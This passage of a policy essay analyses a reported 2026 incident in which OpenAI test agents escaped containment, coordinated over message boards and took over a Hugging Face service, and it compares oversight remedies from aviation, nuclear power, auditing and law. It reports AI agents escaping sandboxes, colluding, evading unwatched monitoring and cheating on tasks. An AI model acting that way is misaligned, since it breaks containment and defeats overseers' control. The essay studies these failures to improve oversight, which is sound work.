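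Future investigations may be harder. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, three safety employees whom OpenAI fired that autumn write that one of them, Tomek Korbak, was METR's technical contact for this investigation and that another, Mikita Balesni, also worked on it. According to Bot Mutiny, the reported reason for the dismissals was alleged mishandling of sensitive information. There is no public evidence that OpenAI fired them because of the investigation. But the three fear that former colleagues are now afraid to work openly with outsiders, and outside investigators need employees to explain what the records mean.

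### Which warnings were good enough to act on?

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs. These signs were not equally strong when judged by the five questions about a warning.

| Question | Emails to executives | Late May sighting | 27 June alert | 5 July takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written down beforehand? | Yes | Not publicly known | Yes, as an alert | Yes, as a security incident |
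| Specific? | Partly: poor monitoring, but apparently not an escape | Yes: messages and forbidden internet access | Yes: agents probing the network during this test | Yes: agents in control of the service |
| Reached someone able to act? | Yes, top executives | Apparently not the leaders who handled the outage | Yes, on-call staff who advised on stopping the test | Yes, but without the news from May |
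| Distinguishable from false alarms? | Hard to tell | Probably, because the agents had really reached the internet | Perhaps not, in a hacking test | Yes, because staff confirmed the takeover |
| Cheap to heed? | Yes for monitoring, less so if it delayed a launch | Yes, by telling the security team | Yes, by stopping one test | Yes, by restarting later |

The strongest warning was the takeover on 5 July. The safeguards had actually failed, so staff didn't need to estimate how likely a failure was. They could have kept the hacking tests off for another week while they looked for other ways out and switched on the monitors. A longer pause might have held up GPT-5.6 Sol or other work, but the research model itself wasn't for release. Agents' first few attempts to reach the internet through the rebuilt service failed, so the repair wasn't careless, but staff were relying on it to contain agents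 that had just found a flaw nobody knew about.

The late May sighting was also specific, and it might have changed the July decision if it had reached the right people. It is better evidence about the company than about any individual. We don't know whether the team that noticed the behaviour reported it, or to whom. They may have thought a curious event in training was a matter for researchers.

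The 27 June alert is harder to judge because OpenAI does not say how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. If its hacking tests set off ten false alarms a week, a reasonable person on call would stop very few tests, but if they set off one a year, letting this test run was a serious mistake.

The emails identified the right weakness, since the missing monitors were one of the main gaps OpenAI later found. Executives could have seen the value of monitoring models without believing that the models would attack anyone. But employees at a large AI company probably raise many safety concerns, and outsiders can't compare these emails with the ones that executives rightly set aside.

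There were also general warnings. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic had described agents escaping their test environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR had documented dozens of other incidents of agent misbehaviour across the major AI companies. These warnings gave companies reason to think another escape was more likely, but no company could have learned from them which test to stop.

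OpenAI seems undecided about how much it should have seen. In its technical report, it writes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the summary it published the same day, it uses "should" instead of "could". Hindsight bias might account for the difference if the May sighting and the June alert were the only signals, but it is a poor excuse for 5 July, when the agents had already taken over one of the company's systems.

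### A security lapse, a new kind of event or the result of haste?

Many security specialists would call this an ordinary lapse. OpenAI let thousands of agents that it was testing for hacking ability share a service that had internet access, and it didn't watch them closely. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises missed signs and gaps in monitoring and governance. OpenAI replies that it had tested the isolated environment and that the agents got out through flaws nobody knew about. This is true, but it isn't a complete defence, because security teams normally assume that unknown flaws exist and add further barriers. OpenAI draws the same lesson in its own report.

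Others see something new in the intrusion. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation and, according to CyberScoop, considers it a failure of alignment as much as of security. One of the outside investigators, who studies such risks for a living, writes in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she hadn't expected what they found. Separate agents divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to help the group. A specialist who had warned about the shared service would probably have imagined one agent getting out rather than 700 cooperating.

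However, the factors behind the intrusion were already known. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* points out that models had been cheating on tests for years and had recently become as good at hacking as leading human experts. It still argues that the event was a misaligned AI going rogue and shouldn't be played down. OpenAI staff had also seen signs of cooperation between agents in May. The scale was new, but the company didn't need to foresee it to keep the test switched off.

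The executives' reply and Robinson's complaint that releasing first and fixing later makes failures inevitable both support the explanation that blames haste. The quick restart on 7 July fits it too. But the main model wasn't intended for release, and staff may have restarted after two days because they thought they had fixed the problem. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed escapes. Those escapes support the haste explanation if the companies were all rushing, but they could also have happened because models like these are hard to contain at any speed.

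The evidence best supports a combination of the first two explanations. The agents behaved in a way that few people expected, and ordinary weaknesses in monitoring and communication gave them six weeks to develop that behaviour. Haste may well explain why those weaknesses existed, but this is the least established part of the explanation. The messages that staff exchanged between 5 and 7 July would be the best test. If someone asked for more time and was told that the schedule didn't allow it, the case for haste would be much stronger. If everyone thought the repair was good enough, the main problem was that they didn't know what their colleagues had seen in May.

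## What has changed these incentives, and would it work at AI companies?

Other industries have improved their safety checks by changing who pays the checker, who inspects, who can speak up without losing their job, and who can impose a delay. The evidence is strongest for payment and inspections, because researchers have tested both on randomly chosen workplaces. AI companies have adopted milder versions of some of these changes, but most are voluntary and could be dropped if a rival got ahead.

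### Paying the auditor from a common fund

Since 1996, the most polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times, measures the factory's emissions and reports to the state regulator. But the factory chooses and pays the auditor.

The system had safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified auditors every two years, auditors could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and those that filed false readings could lose their certificates. Yet a factory could buy an audit for as little as $200, less than it cost to take the measurements, so auditors were presumably inventing some of the readings.

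Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment. It included all 473 factories that needed this kind of audit in two industrial regions, and the researchers randomly chose half in each region for the new system. These factories had to accept a randomly assigned auditor, who received a flat fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit. Each reading had a 20 percent chance of being re-checked by an independent agency, which visited unannounced. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

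Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported that a reading was within the legal limit, often only just within it. The new system cut this by 80 percent, to about 6 percent. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding better auditors. The factories then reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which the regulator punished most severely.

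Duflo and colleagues can't say which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory in the new system got all of them. A simple example suggests that they work better together. Suppose an evaluator knows that an honest but damaging report has a 50 percent chance of losing it a client worth $2 million. Lying then saves it $1 million on average. If somebody re-checks one report in five, the penalty for a lie has to be more than $5 million before honesty pays. But if the client can't choose its evaluator, the evaluator loses nothing by being honest, and even a small penalty is enough. (All these figures are invented.)

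In an AI version, developers would pay into a fund, and a public agency would use it to hire evaluators, assign them to models and have a second evaluator repeat some of the tests. This would be harder than in Gujarat, partly because only a few organisations can test a leading model for dangerous abilities, so the agency may have no choice of evaluator. Pollution can also be measured with an instrument and compared with a legal limit, whereas two honest evaluators can get different results from the same model if one is better at drawing out what it can do. An agency that relied on repeat tests might therefore punish less skilled evaluators as if they had been dishonest.

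The experiment also relied on a strong regulator, which could close a factory or cut off its water and electricity. Without that threat, honest reports would probably have done little to reduce air and river pollution. AI evaluators usually have no regulator with such powers to act on their findings, and they depend on the developer even for access to its models.

Anthropic has started to deal with the access problem. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company now works with "embedded" evaluators, outsiders with roughly an employee's access. He adds that a White House accord on superintelligence has recommended similar steps for the whole industry. An embedded evaluator can find out much more than one given five days with a finished model. But evaluators still have a reason to stay on good terms with the company if it can choose them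 or end the arrangement.

### Random inspections

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency chose some businesses in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these businesses with 409 similar ones that the agency could have chosen but didn't. According to Levine's testimony to Congress (2012), inspected businesses had 9.4 percent fewer injuries and paid 26 percent less in compensation for injured workers, and the improvement lasted at least five years.

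The researchers used compensation claims to count injuries instead of the businesses' own logs. Inspectors often make a business keep better logs, so injuries can seem to rise after an inspection even if the workplace has become safer. The same problem would arise at AI companies if an inspection led them to record more incidents.

Inspections didn't seem to harm the businesses. By 2006, 4.4 percent of the inspected businesses had closed, compared with 5.6 percent of the others, and there was no clear difference in jobs, wages or sales. The sales figures are imprecise, however, and compatible with a fall of 8 percent or a rise of 9 percent.

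A larger study of federal inspections, covering 13,251 of the country's most dangerous workplaces, gave weaker results at first. The federal agency had chosen some of these workplaces by lottery. According to a summary by Arnold Ventures, which funded the work, an inspection reduced serious injuries by 4 percent over about four years, a result that just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimated a reduction of 9 percent over five years. The 4 percent estimate may be too low because it doesn't adjust for the many unchosen workplaces that inspectors visited later anyway. Even so, it implies that the agency spent only about $4,250 per serious injury prevented.

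An inspector at an AI company could choose 50 of the previous month's tests at random and check whether the monitors were on and whether anyone had read the alerts. If 5 percent of the tests had no monitoring, she would have a 92 percent chance of finding at least one of them. Monthly checks like this would probably have revealed the gap in Anthropic's filters for contractors much sooner.

Random inspections are less useful against a danger that no rule covers. A workplace inspector can check a saw against detailed regulations on machine guards, but AI companies mostly write their own rules. The studies also measured ordinary injuries, which are a poor guide to the risk of a disaster, as they were at Texas City.

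### Reviews by other nuclear plants

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the American nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect its own plants. About every two years, INPO sends a team, including staff from other companies' plants, to inspect and grade each plant. INPO keeps the grades from the public but tells the plant's chief executive and discusses them with the heads of the other companies. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums. The plants' owners jointly own this insurer, so each helps pay for the others' accidents.

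The political scientist Joseph Rees described how this worked in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the companies' belief that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. In 1987 the federal regulator shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a harsh criticism of the company's management, and the two top executives soon left. Rees thought this kind of pressure worked partly because the regulator could step in if it failed.

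The effect of the reviews is hard to measure. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer over the next two decades, but the regulator also tightened its rules and operators gained experience. Every plant was in the scheme, so there were no plants outside it to compare. The reviews also had limits. In 2002, more than 20 years after they began, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining.

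David Robinson urged nuclear-style safeguards when he left OpenAI. AI developers have some of the same reasons to watch each other as nuclear companies did, because one company's runaway agents can lead to regulation of all of them. But most nuclear companies in 1979 had local monopolies, so they didn't risk losing customers by letting in another company's engineers. A Google engineer who spent two weeks inside OpenAI would see some of OpenAI's most valuable secrets, and competition law might limit what the two companies could discuss.

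Insurance would help with some risks more than others. If an AI agent broke into a customer's systems, the insurer would have to pay, so it could charge a careless developer more. The insurer would have little reason to charge for a catastrophe whose losses far exceeded the policy's limit. It would also have few past claims to base its prices on, and the models would keep changing.

### Reporting a near miss

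In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning hadn't reached the airline whose plane later crashed. Similarly, the OpenAI leaders who restarted the tests in July 2026 hadn't heard about the agents' message boards.

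The crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA has run it since 1976, because pilots were reluctant to admit their mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which could suspend their licences. NASA removes the names from the reports and warns the industry about hazards. Reporting also protects pilots. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA normally won't fine the pilot or suspend the licence, as long as there was no crime or accident. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others have sent in more than two million reports.

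Nobody has run an experiment to measure how many crashes this has prevented. Because the reports are voluntary, they also can't show whether a hazard is becoming more common. They are better at showing that a hazard exists, which would have been enough in the case of the Virginia mountain.

AI companies could send reports of escaped agents or unmonitored tests to a similar neutral body, although removing names would protect people less than it does in aviation. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but perhaps five companies whose agents could have taken over a particular kind of service, and a manager might easily guess which of a dozen colleagues had written the report. The aviation regulator can also waive the punishment that pilots fear, because the regulator is the one that would impose it. AI employees mainly fear being fired, and no neutral body can stop a company from doing that.

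### Whistleblower law and OpenAI's dismissals

Whistleblower laws try to give employees this protection. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, where a whistleblower can often claim a share of the money that the government recovers, but only 14 percent in other industries. Of the employees whose names became public, 82 percent said they had been fired, had resigned under pressure or had lost important responsibilities. Rewards therefore seem to encourage people to speak up, but doing so is still risky. Such rewards are harder to copy in AI safety, because a warning that prevents a disaster doesn't usually recover any money.

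California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, forbids companies from punishing safety staff for reporting a serious danger, whether they report it to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager who can act on it. The largest developers must also let employees report anonymously inside the company, and must tell them each month what the company is doing about their report.

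The most prominent dispute over who can speak concerns three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October 2026. Much of what follows comes from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which summarises reports by TechCrunch and CNBC.

OpenAI says an investigation found the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. A spokesperson described a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader praised their work and wrote that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI didn't answer directly when TechCrunch asked which policies the three had broken.

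The researchers give a very different account. Korbak says he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. But he wrote that talking to METR was his job, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The three say in a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies that the company was still working out its policies for the Hugging Face investigation at the time. Balesni was arranging commitments between companies to keep AI models easy to monitor. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

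Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting, she says, and didn't remove it when she asked. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes. All three deny leaking information to the press about OpenAI's newest models. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that they believe OpenAI used pretexts to punish them for being outspoken or working with outside researchers.

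There is too little public evidence to decide between these accounts. All three had raised safety concerns or called for slower AI development in September, which fits their explanation, but so had many others in the industry. Companies often have good reasons not to discuss individual employees, so OpenAI's silence about the details isn't an admission. Bot Mutiny found no report of an outside review testing either account.

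The three wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak and operate" in ways that had been normal at OpenAI. This is second-hand evidence from people with a stake in the dispute, but the claim is plausible even if OpenAI is right about what the three did. A researcher who doesn't know which action crossed the line may avoid anything similar, for example by sending METR fewer details or waiting a week for a lawyer's approval. OpenAI could reduce this fear by explaining the rule to its staff without revealing the evidence about individuals. The psychologist James Reason used the term "just culture" for one in which people can safely admit mistakes because they know which conduct the organisation will punish.

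California's new law might not help in a case like Korbak's, because it protects employees who report to certain people and offices, and private evaluators such as METR aren't among them. This gap will matter more as companies rely more on outside evaluators.

### Making everyone wait

A compulsory waiting period makes extra testing cheaper. In the earlier example, the company launched because a week's delay was too expensive. If the law made every company wait 60 days before releasing a new model, an extra week of tests during that time would cost little more than the testers' time, and the company would want to run them. It also wouldn't lose customers to a rival, since the rival would have to wait too.

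Unlike the FDA's deadlines, a waiting period sets a minimum time for checks. But the minimum could become a deadline if companies planned every launch for day 61. A tester who needed until day 70 would then face the same pressure as before.

Most current proposals focus on what a company does with a model before anyone else can use it. For example, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer send an auditor a short digital fingerprint of each new version of a model, then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed number of days. The period would start at ten days and might rise to 90. The auditor could use the fingerprint to check that the company had tested the same version it later used. The auditor could also allow early use in an emergency. Developers could continue training in the meantime, because a rule against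 that would give them a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

Even ten days would be more than some outside evaluators get now. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that the UK AI Security Institute had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026.

A delay that applied only to public release might achieve much less. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against such delays unless companies also delay development and internal use. One worry is that a company could meanwhile use its model to build a more capable one, while outsiders could examine neither. An American executive order of June 2026 has this weakness. Under the order, as the Internet Governance Project (2026) describes it, developers can voluntarily give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before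 they release it to other trusted partners. Nothing in that description would stop a developer from using the model internally.

### Anthropic's delays

In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. He wrote that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Lotz (2026) adds in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the announcement came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, so the company now has public shareholders who may dislike delays.

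After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require every leading developer to observe a similar wait, of perhaps 60 to 90 days, and to let a government agency extend it.

The figures below are forecasters' estimates of how much these measures would slow AI down. They come from Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), written for the AI Futures Project, and Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), which uses the same project's model. "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.

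| Measure | What it would postpone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | 2 months | Lifland |
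| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

Lifland's figures are medians from very wide ranges, and he thinks two to three days is slightly too low. The training delay has such a small effect because Anthropic's researchers keep working in the meantime and can apply what they learn to the run when it starts in January. Waiting to use new models for research has a larger effect because the wait applies to every model, although researchers can still work with the previous one, which is usually only slightly worse.

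Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland could both be right, because a delay can reduce a company's lead without slowing AI down much. The delay also gives the security team six more weeks before there is a new model to steal. If the company uses that time well, the delay could be more useful than one would expect from the two or three days.

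Outsiders can't easily tell whether the delay is real. In the discussion under StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one commenter asked whether Anthropic might have just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that somebody would probably blow the whistle on such an obvious deception. That answer is reasonable only if employees feel safe reporting it. After earlier slowdowns, the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than one-off decisions by individual companies.

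Amodei hopes other companies will copy Anthropic's practices. He asks new recruits to tell the employers they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those employers almost always become more interested in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this idea but points out that candidates may praise a practice just to seem a good fit for Anthropic. It is also a weak way to get other companies to adopt long delays, which cost far more than most of the practices that attract recruits.

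### What the law now requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act imposes its main duties on companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act has a similar revenue threshold, according to Lawfare, although startups dispute that this spares them the extra work. The European Union's AI Act has binding rules for the most capable models, and companies can follow its voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply.

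| Subject | California | EU Code of Practice | Does it reward care? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish one, follow it, and justify any material change within 30 days | Keep one and send each update to the EU's AI Office | Partly, because companies must keep their promises but can promise less |
| New models | Publish a summary of the risk assessment by release | Send the AI Office a detailed report by release | Only if somebody checks the report |
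| Incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Partly, because a company that monitors less has less to report |
| Risk management | Explain the company's own approach, and regularly send the state a summary of risks from internal use | Set limits on risk in advance, test against them, normally use outside evaluators, and give safety staff enough people, money and computing power | Yes under the Code, if officials can judge what is enough |

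California now requires companies to follow their own frameworks. If OpenAI had promised its superalignment team a fifth of its computing power in such a framework, breaking that promise could have been illegal. But the requirement also gives cautious lawyers a reason to remove ambitious promises. The law lets companies do this if they publish a justification, and Zhu notes that neither California nor the EU requires a list of every change.

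The incident rules require much less than near-miss reporting would. California's law covers four kinds of critical incident, and three of them involve death, injury or other actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody, so whether a similar event counted might depend on how a lawyer read the fourth definition. Under a similar rule, the United Airlines crew probably wouldn't have had to report that they had narrowly missed a mountain.

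California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, while the EU can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Suppose a company with revenue of $50 billion could avoid a $40 million delay by skipping required tests, and had a 10 percent chance of being caught. The expected fine would be at most $100,000 in California and $150 million in the EU. Only the European fine could change the decision, and regulators rarely impose the maximum. A company might still obey California's law to protect its reputation, or because its employees would refuse to break it.

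The Code's rule on resources comes closest to addressing the problem of a safety team that has plenty of staff but can't get computing power, but it is also the hardest to enforce. An official can easily see whether a report arrived on time, but would need to know a lot about the company's models to judge whether its safety team needed twice as many chips. The paperwork could at least give an inspector something to compare with what the staff were doing.

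### What Congress might do

Congress hasn't passed a comparable law. Lotz reports that states have led AI regulation so far, and that politicians in Washington are still arguing about whether federal law should override state laws. Calls for new restrictions are growing, and the balance of power in Congress is about to shift.

Amodei's outline for a federal law would require much more than publication. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, disclose serious incidents, and accept embedded evaluators and outside tests. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. States could set stricter rules in most areas, and a company that had followed the federal law could still be sued for negligence.

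Mowshowitz agrees that the law should keep liability but doesn't think it is enough on its own. Lifland supports the evaluators, the tests and the power to block a model. He would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research than make each training run depend on proof of safety, partly because the science of judging these risks is still so poor. Officials deciding whether to block a model would face that problem, and they would know much less about the model than the company did.

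Amodei proposes that government agencies or organisations they license should do the testing. Licences alone probably wouldn't make the tests honest, since Gujarat's auditors already had certificates when they reported false readings. If a developer could still choose and pay its own licensed evaluator, Congress would recreate the system that Duflo and colleagues found to be corrupt. Congress could avoid this by having the agency assign the evaluators, pay them from a common fund and repeat some of their tests, though the agency would first need enough evaluators to choose from.
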